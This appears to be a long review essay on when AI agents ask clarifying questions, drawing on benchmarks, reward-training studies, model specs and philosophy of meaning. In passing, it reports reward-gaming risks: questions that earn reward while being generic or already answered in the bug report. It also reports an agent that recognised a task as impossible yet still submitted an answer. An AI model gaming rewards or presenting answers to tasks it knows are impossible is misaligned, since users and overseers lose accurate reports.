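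Other differences between AI and human assistants are harder to explain away. AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, against 5% for human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human ones. Turns in which users corrected the assistant or rephrased a request together made up 23% with AI assistants and 7% with human ones. In WildChat, 12% of user messages dealt with a misunderstanding, rising to 30% when the user's previous message had also dealt with one.

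Giving extra output can partly replace asking. An assistant that doesn't know whether the user wants a story or a plan for one can write both, and the user can ignore whichever they don't need. An agent often can't do this. For example, it can't archive the same reports both by date and by version.

The people in MultiWOZ had somewhat different tasks from the AI assistants' users, and the logs come from earlier OpenAI models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what assistants do now.

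Somewhat later models showed a similar tendency to answer too early in simulated conversations. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 dialogues with simulated users, some of whom gave vague, contradictory or irrelevant replies. The models' decisions got worse as the dialogues went on.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

An assistant may fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these two causes using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models each answered the questions and, separately, judged whether they were ambiguous.

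When models had to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but were even less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, even when the passages support more than one answer.

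The real gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than the measured one. Most models also saw ambiguity where there was none, and without the passages several of them called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't identify what makes them ambiguous. Asking every time would quickly annoy users. The answering prompt also told models to answer directly, which discourages questions.

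The paper appeared in May 2026 but tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other older or smaller models. It is better evidence that a model can recognise the need for clarification without asking for it than of how often current models ask.

Models find many more gaps in a request when told to look for them. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three versions of each of 750 programming problems. One left out a goal, one left out a technical requirement, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. They told eleven coding agents to clarify before writing code. In their first replies, the agents asked about 77–87% of the points that experts considered necessary for understanding the request.

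The agents had the most trouble with vague terms such as "clean up", which are the closest match to "old" in "archive the old reports". A vague term is harder to notice than a missing requirement because the instruction still looks complete. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write code straight from the ambiguous versions, it solved 6.7% of the problems with a vague term and 10.4% of those with a missing requirement, compared with 89% when it had full information.

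### Finding gaps during a task

Agents usually have to notice that something is missing, often in the middle of a task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks. They chose tasks that leading models could usually complete, then had annotators create three to five gaps in each. Of the gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions. One task asked for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another referred to countries in "the Middle East", which can include different countries for different users.

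Agents could ask questions through a tool called "ask_human". A language model compared each question with the list of gaps. If the question targeted one of them, the model supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". It also rejected questions too broad to pick out a particular gap, and if a question covered several gaps, it answered about only one.

With complete information, the four models in the main experiment finished 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide when to ask for it, they finished 4–24%. Trinh and colleagues also ran newer models on the version with missing information.

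| Model (database / software tasks) | Success with complete information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not reported | 39% / 15% | 63% / 35% |
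| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 27% / 32% | 52% / 55% |

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also use a score that penalises irrelevant questions:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it a score of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the original four on database tasks, at 57.5%, but lowest on software tasks, at 29.9%.

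The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. When a task called for "mentorship badges", GPT-5.4 dropped "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad or badly aimed. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five. It was the only model that explicitly recognised some tasks as impossible, but it still submitted an answer.

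The drop to 4–24% overstates how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an 80% chance of asking about each gap, independently, it would resolve all four gaps in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of tasks. The last column of the table is therefore a better measure of how well agents noticed gaps. Even by that measure, none of the original four agents asked about more than 36% of the gaps in software tasks.

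Such results can go out of date quickly. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of gaps that the model asked about rose from 25% to 53% across both kinds of task, and its success rate rose from 9% to 29%. The benchmark doesn't show what OpenAI changed. The still newer GPT-6.1 Sol asked plenty of questions on Tang and colleagues' larger planning tasks but missed most of the facts that mattered. For some recent models, choosing the right questions may now be a bigger problem than asking enough of them.

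Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench become visible only after the agent has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but couldn't inspect the databases or run queries, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had that access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss many gaps, but one that waits may already have done a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

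### The cost of a late answer

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures the cost of waiting. Its running example is an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. The researchers describe the loss with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VoI(t) is the value of receiving the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 80% of the actions depended on the meaning of "quarter", the answer is worth at most a fifth of its value at the start. The bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

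To test the idea, the researchers gave agents 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points. Each point was a percentage of the steps that the same model usually needed with the full request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on how well they noticed that information was missing. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means that the request left unclear what to produce, and "input" means that it didn't specify which data to use.

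| Task and missing information | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool-use tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Software tasks, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Software tasks, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

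On the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about the input was less valuable at first and lost its value more gradually.

On the software tasks, even a very late answer was better than none. Code is easy to rewrite, so early steps may constrain an agent less than the formula assumes. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which may be why the numbers sometimes rise with delay or exceed the result with full information.

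In the paper's detailed results, answers after the midpoint left the agent worse off than never asking only in some cases, and mostly by a few percentage points. These results don't support the abstract's broader claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In a separate set of simulated office tasks, the timing of answers made no reliable difference, but these tasks were so hard that even fully informed agents rarely succeeded.

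In a separate test of 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks, three models could ask questions freely. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came halfway through. Both are late for a question about the goal, judging by the short tool-use tasks.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is a strange label because every request was incomplete and the model asked questions in about half of its sessions. Agents could, however, complete some of the tasks without the missing information. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Claude's better questions. But they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. For example, GPT-5.2 asked whether to use first-quarter data from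 the fiscal or calendar year, while Claude asked more broadly about the output format. Claude may have succeeded more often because it was better at the office tasks.

### Questions in everyday use

Researchers planted the gaps in all these tests, so the results don't show how often agents ask during ordinary work. The best public evidence on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers half a million sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions.

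This suggests that Claude Code can partly detect when it is likely to be wrong, but "clarification" has a broad meaning here. When Anthropic looked at why the agent paused its work, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 12% were to request credentials or access and 11% were to get approval. Some choices between approaches do help reveal what a user means, such as "Should I sort by date or by version?", but others are purely technical.

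The percentages are shares of stops, so they don't measure how often vague requests led to a question. Claude also sorted the stops, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. The agent could presumably have obtained some of that information earlier by asking.

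### Do rewards for immediate answers explain it?

A common explanation for why AI agents ask so few questions is that training rewards immediate answers. Developers typically train a model on people's judgements of its replies. Someone who sees only one reply will often prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, because the question becomes useful only once the user responds. Su and Cardie suggest that models therefore learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues see a similar problem in most coding benchmarks, where a lucky guess scores as well as an answer obtained from the user.

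This explanation fits the results of Su and Cardie, whose models often recognised ambiguity and answered anyway. It is less convincing for GPT-5.4 on HiL-Bench, because the model seems to have missed many of the gaps altogether. It could still be partly right there, since a model that isn't rewarded for asking is less likely to learn to look for gaps.

If rewards are the cause, changing them should change how models ask. In 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi tried this by judging each possible reply to an ambiguous question by the final answers it led to. They simulated what would follow each reply, including how users who meant different things would answer a clarifying question. In 2025, CollabLLM applied the same idea to longer conversations, rewarding a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the exchange. Three projects from 2026 reward the questions themselves.

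**Rewarding information.** Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The agent handles customer requests for a simulated shop or airline. Each time it uses a tool, the small model looks at the result and decides whether to ask the user something. During training, it proposes several questions for the same situation, and a simulated user answers each one. The reward for a question is:

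R = (log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)) / L

G is a written description of what the user wants, and L is its length. x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer. P is the probability the small model itself assigns to G. A question earns a positive reward if its answer makes G more likely under the model. Not asking earns zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than no question. Training then makes the better questions in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

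The simulated user had to withhold information unless the model asked a specific, relevant question. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards by asking something generic, such as "Is there anything else I should know?"

Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the small trained model asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. The gains from the small model are modest, about two more successes per agent on the 115 shop tasks and three more on the 50 airline tasks. But it had trained only on shop tasks, so the airline result suggests that it learned something general about asking.

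Deng and colleagues tested two variations of the reward with one of the agents, and both led to less success than asking no questions. Average success was 17.8% with the full reward and 15.4% without any questions. It fell to 13.2% when a language model scored the quality of the questions instead, and to 12.8% when the reward was based on the probability of the true goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it.

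**Rewarding relevant questions that users can answer.** In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to question users about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent starts on the fix. They first measured which kinds of missing information did most to predict whether the agent succeeded. Error messages and similar details came out on top, although the uncertainty was too large to establish the full ranking. The model then learned from 3,000 example sets of questions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out questions and received rewards. Each set of questions went through four checks:

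1. Does the bug report already contain the answers?
2. Are the questions specific to this report, or could they go with any report?
3. Could the user answer them?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that help most?

A set that failed a check earned nothing for that check or the later ones. This order prevents some obvious tricks, such as asking questions whose answers are already in the report. Those are very easy for the user to answer, so without the earlier checks the model could earn points for them at the third step.

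On 250 incomplete reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without questions and 36.8% with the trained model's questions. With the full reports, it fixed 41.6%. GPT-5's questions led to almost the same result as the trained model's (35.6%, or three fewer bugs), but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report and the trained model asked 3.0. When the model learned from examples alone, the agent fixed only 24.2%, so most of the improvement came from the rewards. Without the check on whether users could answer, the agent fixed 24.4%. Questions that users can't answer seem to hurt the agent's work as well as waste users' time, perhaps because they fill its context with useless material.

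Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks like those in HiL-Bench. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Counting only the rewards for individual questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above 25%, the point at which the expected gain (0.25 × 0.3) equals the expected loss (0.75 × 0.1).

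The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 tasks of each kind, from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so we don't know how well the skill carries over to real requests, where the gaps are less tidy.

Together, these results are good evidence that rewards can change how often and how well models ask questions. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training caused models to ask too few, since a suitable reward might teach a model to ask more whatever the original cause. Comparing the same model before and after training on people's judgements would test that cause more directly.

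None of the three 2026 rewards gives credit for an answer that will be useful again in a later task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give error details more than three times the weight of the behaviour the user expects, because error details help more with fixing the bug. That is sensible for a single bug, but an agent that learns what a user means by "old" earns no extra reward for the later requests this would help with. Agents trained this way could become very good at collecting facts while building little shared language with their users.

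### Written guidance and question tools

Developers also write guidelines for when their models should ask. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, includes the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, under the spec, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, lists a similar guideline about stating assumptions and asking "when appropriate".

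OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A new subsection on context covers how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is close to treating an instruction as evidence of what the user wants, and it may lead models to infer more and ask less when they know a user well.

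The change is probably not dramatic, though. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic similarly tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same with their models.

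Phrases like "as appropriate" and "genuine ambiguity" leave the model to decide whether a particular doubt is worth the user's time. One way to decide is to calculate the value of information. The written guidance also does little to explain why some models ask more often than others. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the office tasks, but GPT-5.4 asked much less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on HiL-Bench.

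Coding agents also have built-in ways to ask. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, and that OpenAI's Codex and the coding program Cursor have interactive modes. A tool makes asking easier, but the agent still has to judge when to ask. Every agent in the main test on HiL-Bench had such a tool, yet most of them didn't mention most of the gaps.

Requests for permission can also reveal misunderstandings, and by default Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. But people often turn this check off as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a mistake.

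## Examples as a way to settle what a word covers

A user who struggles to define "old" may still know at a glance whether a particular report is old, so an agent can ask about cases instead of definitions. Cases also help check definitions, because people sometimes use a word differently from how they define it.

### Who chooses the example

The user can give examples by pointing to three reports and saying "archive the ones like these". The agent then has to work out what the three have in common, which is hard if they fit every sense of "old". People choose more helpful examples when they know they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), participants moved across a set of tiles, either just to do the task or to show a learner how it worked. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of tiles. They also made a slightly larger share of their visits (87% against 82%) to coloured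 tiles, the ones the learner was unsure about. So an agent can infer more from a report the user chose as an example than from one it saw the user archive.

With a probe example, the agent chooses the case, so it can pick one that tests what it is unsure about. It can use a real report, which the user can open and check, or invent one if the folder contains nothing suitable.

The agent can also do a small part of the work and show the user the result, such as the first ten reports it would archive. The agent doesn't choose this sample to resolve a particular doubt, so the user may spot a misunderstanding the agent hadn't considered. The user can find reports wrongly included in the list, but to find ones wrongly left out, they also need to see some of the reports the agent would keep. Reactions are harder to interpret when the work takes skill. If a user dislikes a sample summary, the agent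 may have misunderstood the request or just written badly.

### Why borderline cases are more informative

Suppose for now that "old" depends only on age, and that the agent considers 16 cut-offs equally likely: 3 months, 6 months, and so on up to 48. A report is old once it reaches the cut-off. The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A yes-or-no answer removes at most 1 bit on average, and only if the agent considers both answers equally likely. The agent therefore needs to ask about at least four cases to be sure of finding the cut-off, and four are enough if each one splits the remaining cut-offs in half.

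If the user's cut-off is 18 months, the exchange goes like this:

| Age of the report | User's answer | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Old | 3 to 24 months (8 left) |
| 12 months | Not old | 15 to 24 months (4 left) |
| 18 months | Old | 15 or 18 months (2 left) |
| 15 months | Not old | 18 months |

The agent would have learned nothing by asking about a typical old report, such as a five-year-old one, because that report is old under all 16 cut-offs. Asking about a three-month-old report would be only a little better, with an expected information gain of 0.34 bits, because just one of the cut-offs makes it old. An agent that started at three months and worked upwards three months at a time would need 8.4 cases on average and sometimes 15.

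The agent can distinguish twice as many cut-offs by asking about one more case, and ten cases are enough for 1,000 cut-offs. But the extra precision is often unnecessary. For example, the agent can skip the last case in the table if no report in the folder is between 15 and 18 months old.

"Borderline" here means that the agent is unsure, though the user may find the case easy. For example, a user with a firm cut-off of 18 months would have no trouble classifying a 24-month-old report.

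### Inconsistent answers and words with no single scale

Four cases are enough only if every answer is right. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, the chance of four right answers is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The agent can't detect a wrong answer, because each of the 16 possible series of four answers fits exactly one cut-off. If the user wrongly says that the 24-month-old report isn't old, then answers the next three cases correctly, the agent will settle on 27 months and leave behind every report between 18 and 26 months old.

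A more careful agent would lower the probability of the cut-offs that an answer contradicts instead of ruling them out, so later answers could raise it again. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information, and the agent needs about eight cases instead of four. Asking about the same report twice probably won't help much, since the user may remember the first answer and repeat it, so a different report of about the same age is a better test.

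Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. People presumably make the fewest on clear cases and the most near their own cut-off, which is where the halving method ends up. The cases that look most informative in theory may therefore get the least reliable answers.

The method fails more badly when a word doesn't follow a single scale. Suppose "old" depends on four yes-or-no facts about a report: whether it is over a year old, whether a newer version exists, whether it is a draft, and whether anyone has opened it this quarter. These facts make 16 kinds of report. If any combination of these kinds could count as old, the word would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible meanings, and the agent would have to ask about all 16 kinds, because an answer about one would imply nothing about the others. When "old" depended only on age, a single answer settled many cases, because a user who calls an 18-month-old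 report old will say the same of a 24-month-old one.

An agent that wrongly assumes a word depends on a single scale, such as age, can also misread correct answers. A user may agree that a 24-month-old report is "old" because there is a newer version, while the agent records the answer as evidence about age. The agent can guard against this by changing one fact at a time between examples, or by asking why. It can learn as much from "Yes, because there's a newer version" as from several examples.

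In practice, people don't use "old" in 65,536 different ways. An agent that expects simple rules can work out the user's rule from far fewer cases, provided that rule is in fact simple.

### Having a model write the examples

Older methods selected informative examples from an existing collection. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them instead. They gave it the conversation so far and a description of the task, and asked for the edge case that would reveal most about what the person wanted. They also had it write questions, and compared both approaches with more familiar methods.

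| Method | What participants did | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Judged real news articles that came up at random | 30 |
| Varied examples | Judged real news articles from 15 groups of similar articles in turn | 31 |
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about what they wanted | 86 |
| Probe examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 wrote | 80 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | 80 |
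| Open questions | Answered GPT-4's questions in their own words | 81 |

Each participant used one method on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what looks like an email address. The methods with real articles covered only the first topic. After up to five minutes, participants judged new cases. GPT-4 used what they had written to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure also rewarded methods that raised this score quickly.

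The email task is the closest to settling what a word covers. Probe examples were the only method with a statistically significant advantage over asking nothing there, and written descriptions did slightly worse than asking nothing. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

For articles, GPT-4's methods worked better than having people judge real articles, and the open questions worked especially well. This makes sense because a reaction to one article reveals little about a person's range of interests, while an answer about their hobbies can be relevant to dozens of articles. For stealing bread, Li and colleagues couldn't establish that any of GPT-4's methods worked better than a written description.

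Participants generally found judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description. They also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating for coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 after they saw the test cases about bread.

Participants could add reasons to their answers, so they didn't always treat the probe examples as simple yes-or-no cases. When GPT-4 asked about stealing from a large company to feed a family, one participant accepted it but added that stealing to get back at the company would be a problem, which was a case GPT-4 hadn't asked about.

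The 2023 abstract gives open questions and edge cases as examples of what works, but the abstract of the published version, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), mentions only open questions. These matched or beat every older method on all three topics. The published version also reports similar results with Mixtral, an open model. Each combination of method and topic had only 19 to 31 people, and the three topics had 16, 28 and 54 test cases. The study is good evidence for letting a model ask the questions, but weaker evidence that it should ask about examples.

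Later researchers have mostly worked on choosing better questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024), by a team that overlaps with the original one, starts from the finding that language models struggle with crucial parts of the task. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025), the model simulates possible answers and asks questions that reduce its uncertainty, which brings the method closer to the cut-off calculation. *TO-GATE* (2025) describes a training method that penalises ineffective questions, but its test conversations came from GPT-4, so real users may respond differently.

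*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that, in a summarisation task, assistants often had near-perfect success rates when the user volunteered their preferences, but much lower rates when they had to draw those preferences out. The main difficulty was therefore discovering the preferences rather than applying them.

### Turning a person's own concept into a classifier

For a concept with no single scale, a person may have to judge hundreds of examples. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) asked 14 people to each teach a computer one visual concept, such as "gourmet tuna" or "healthy dish". Each person began with a few phrases for what the concept included and, if they wished, what it excluded, such as canned tuna for "gourmet tuna". They then judged 100 images that matched the phrases, and the system trained a small classifier on their answers. In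 each of five further rounds, they judged another 100 images, which the system picked because the classifier was unsure about them.

The whole process took about 24 minutes for 600 images. The resulting classifiers were 16% better at ranking matching images above the rest than classifiers given only the concept's name.

Stretcu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the judgements of paid crowd workers, who had instructions from the person whose concept it was, including notes on difficult cases. For the seven hardest concepts, classifiers trained on 600 judgements from that person did better than classifiers trained on 3,000 from the crowd. Careless crowd work may explain some of the gap, but the gap appeared only for the hard concepts, so people probably knew things about their concepts that they didn't manage to put into the instructions.

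The evidence that borderline images were responsible is weaker, because the study didn't compare them with random images. When Li and colleagues simulated users for the article task, they found no significant difference between choosing existing articles at random, for variety and for uncertainty. The halving method's advantage over choosing cases at random may therefore shrink a lot when a concept has many dimensions.

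Written descriptions have also become much more effective as language models have improved. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had 37 people build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model. The instructions gave the best results, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, as in Ask-F1) 0.141 higher than labelling. Most of the improvement came in the first five minutes, and after that people struggled to make their instructions better.

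This comparison of examples with descriptions also reflects a difference between models, because the instructions went to a large language model and the labels trained a simpler classifier. Participants found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about which comments to remove but couldn't explain it, and writing instructions easiest when they had a clear, general idea. Some combined the two by taking comments the filter had got wrong and adding them to their instructions.

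### Showing and telling

Psychologists have compared examples and descriptions more directly, with people as both teachers and learners. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had pairs play a game in which some objects earned points and others lost them. There were eight kinds of object, each pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. In the simplest version, one feature determined an object's value. In harder versions, the value depended on combinations of features, such as solid and pink or hollow and blue.

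The teacher knew the values of eight kinds of object, and the learner didn't. Half the teachers sent written messages, and the others played a round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners had to give the value of each kind. Across 208 pairs, learners who had received messages did better, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had only watched tended to infer a rule simpler than the real one.

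In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or fill. Their messages were much less useful, because they had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which doesn't help with the next round. The demonstrations were about as good as before.

How a user should explain "old reports" to an agent depends on what the agent can see. If the user knows that "old" means "replaced by a newer version", and the agent can see which reports have newer versions, the user should say so. But if the user recognises old reports by their layout, and the agent can see only file names and dates, the agent can't use the description "the ones with the old layout". Pointing to a few of them at least identifies those files, and may reveal a pattern in the dates.

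Examples can probably do more than the experiments show. In the second experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the maximum score, so teachers were mostly playing well instead of picking cases to rule out a mistake. Learners also couldn't ask about a case that puzzled them, and they found the harder rules more difficult than their teachers did. A probe example addresses both problems because the learner picks the case.

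Telling can also leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later or never that triangles were worthless. For very easy rules, showing may even be better. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that artificial agents learned easy tasks better from demonstrations and harder ones better from language. However, those agents had to invent their language, which a user and a modern AI agent don't have to do.

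### Gavagai and grue

Two famous philosophical arguments suggest that examples can never fix what a word means. The first comes from W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and starts testing the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

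1. The linguist's evidence is the set of cases in which speakers accept or reject the word.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and neither occurs without a rabbit.
3. Speakers would therefore give the same answers whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit, undetached rabbit parts or a rabbit stage.
4. So no number of cases can show which of these it means.

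The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", since two parts of one rabbit are different parts. But the linguist would have to translate "same" first, and Quine argues that the linguist could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

Nelson Goodman's argument, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is about cases that nobody has examined yet. Goodman invents the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every green emerald that anyone has examined is also grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about the next emerald after it. Applied to a user and an agent, the argument is:

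1. The agent has seen the user judge a limited number of cases.
2. For any rule that fits those judgements, there is another rule that also fits them but gives a different answer in some new case.
3. The judgements support both rules equally, so they cannot tell the agent which one to use.
4. So the agent needs something besides examples to settle what the word covers.

Goodman argues that whether "grue" seems artificial, with a date built into it, depends on which words we start with. His word "bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's solution is to prefer words like "green" because people have a long record of using them to make predictions.

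Quine's puzzle matters little to an agent that is moving files. If the agent takes "report" to mean "undetached report parts", it will still archive the right files. The difference could matter if the user asks how many old reports there are and some are split across three files, but one more example would then reveal the difference.

Goodman's puzzle is more practical. Suppose every case the user has judged came from the finance folder. "Replaced by a newer version" fits all the answers, but so does "replaced by a newer version in the finance folder, and more than a year old anywhere else". An agent that has learned the wrong rule will find out only when it reaches another folder. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study of comment filters had the same worry. If all the comments they labelled happened to include the word "Texas", the AI might learn to remove comments about Texas.

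Examples alone cannot single out one rule, but they don't have to if both partners generalise in similar ways. Suppose the agent starts out 98% sure that the user's rule is the simple one and gives the two-part rule 2%. If both rules fit every case, no number of cases will change those odds of 49 to 1. The agent therefore chooses between the rules based on its prior expectations, and if these match the user's, a handful of examples is enough. This is how people can often learn a new word from very few examples, even though countless strange rules would fit them.

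Where habits differ, the same process makes the agent confidently wrong, and more examples of the same sort won't correct it. People have this problem with each other too. In Sumers and colleagues' experiments, some learners inferred overly simple rules. People and AI models may be further apart, since they differ measurably even in how they describe unfamiliar figures. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classifiers can be confident about cases people find ambiguous, and unsure about cases people find clear. An agent that uses its own uncertainty to pick probe examples may therefore ask about the wrong ones.

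The practical remedy is to vary the details that shouldn't matter. The agent could ask about a report from a different folder, and the person filtering comments could label one about Texas that they want to keep. The agent can often do this more easily, because the user would first have to guess which odd rule the agent might have learned. A definition doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the agent also has to work out what the words in it cover.

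### When the user has no settled meaning

The cut-off calculation assumes that one of the 16 cut-offs is already right and the agent only has to find it. But the user may never have thought about where "old" begins. If so, the objection goes, there is no boundary for the agent to find, and asking about cases creates one.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), people changed their standards as they judged examples. Nine professionals who build products with language models graded a model's outputs as good or bad, mostly for the task of extracting names from tweets. A tool called EvalGen used the grades to select automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One was unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, and said "I think it's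 hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

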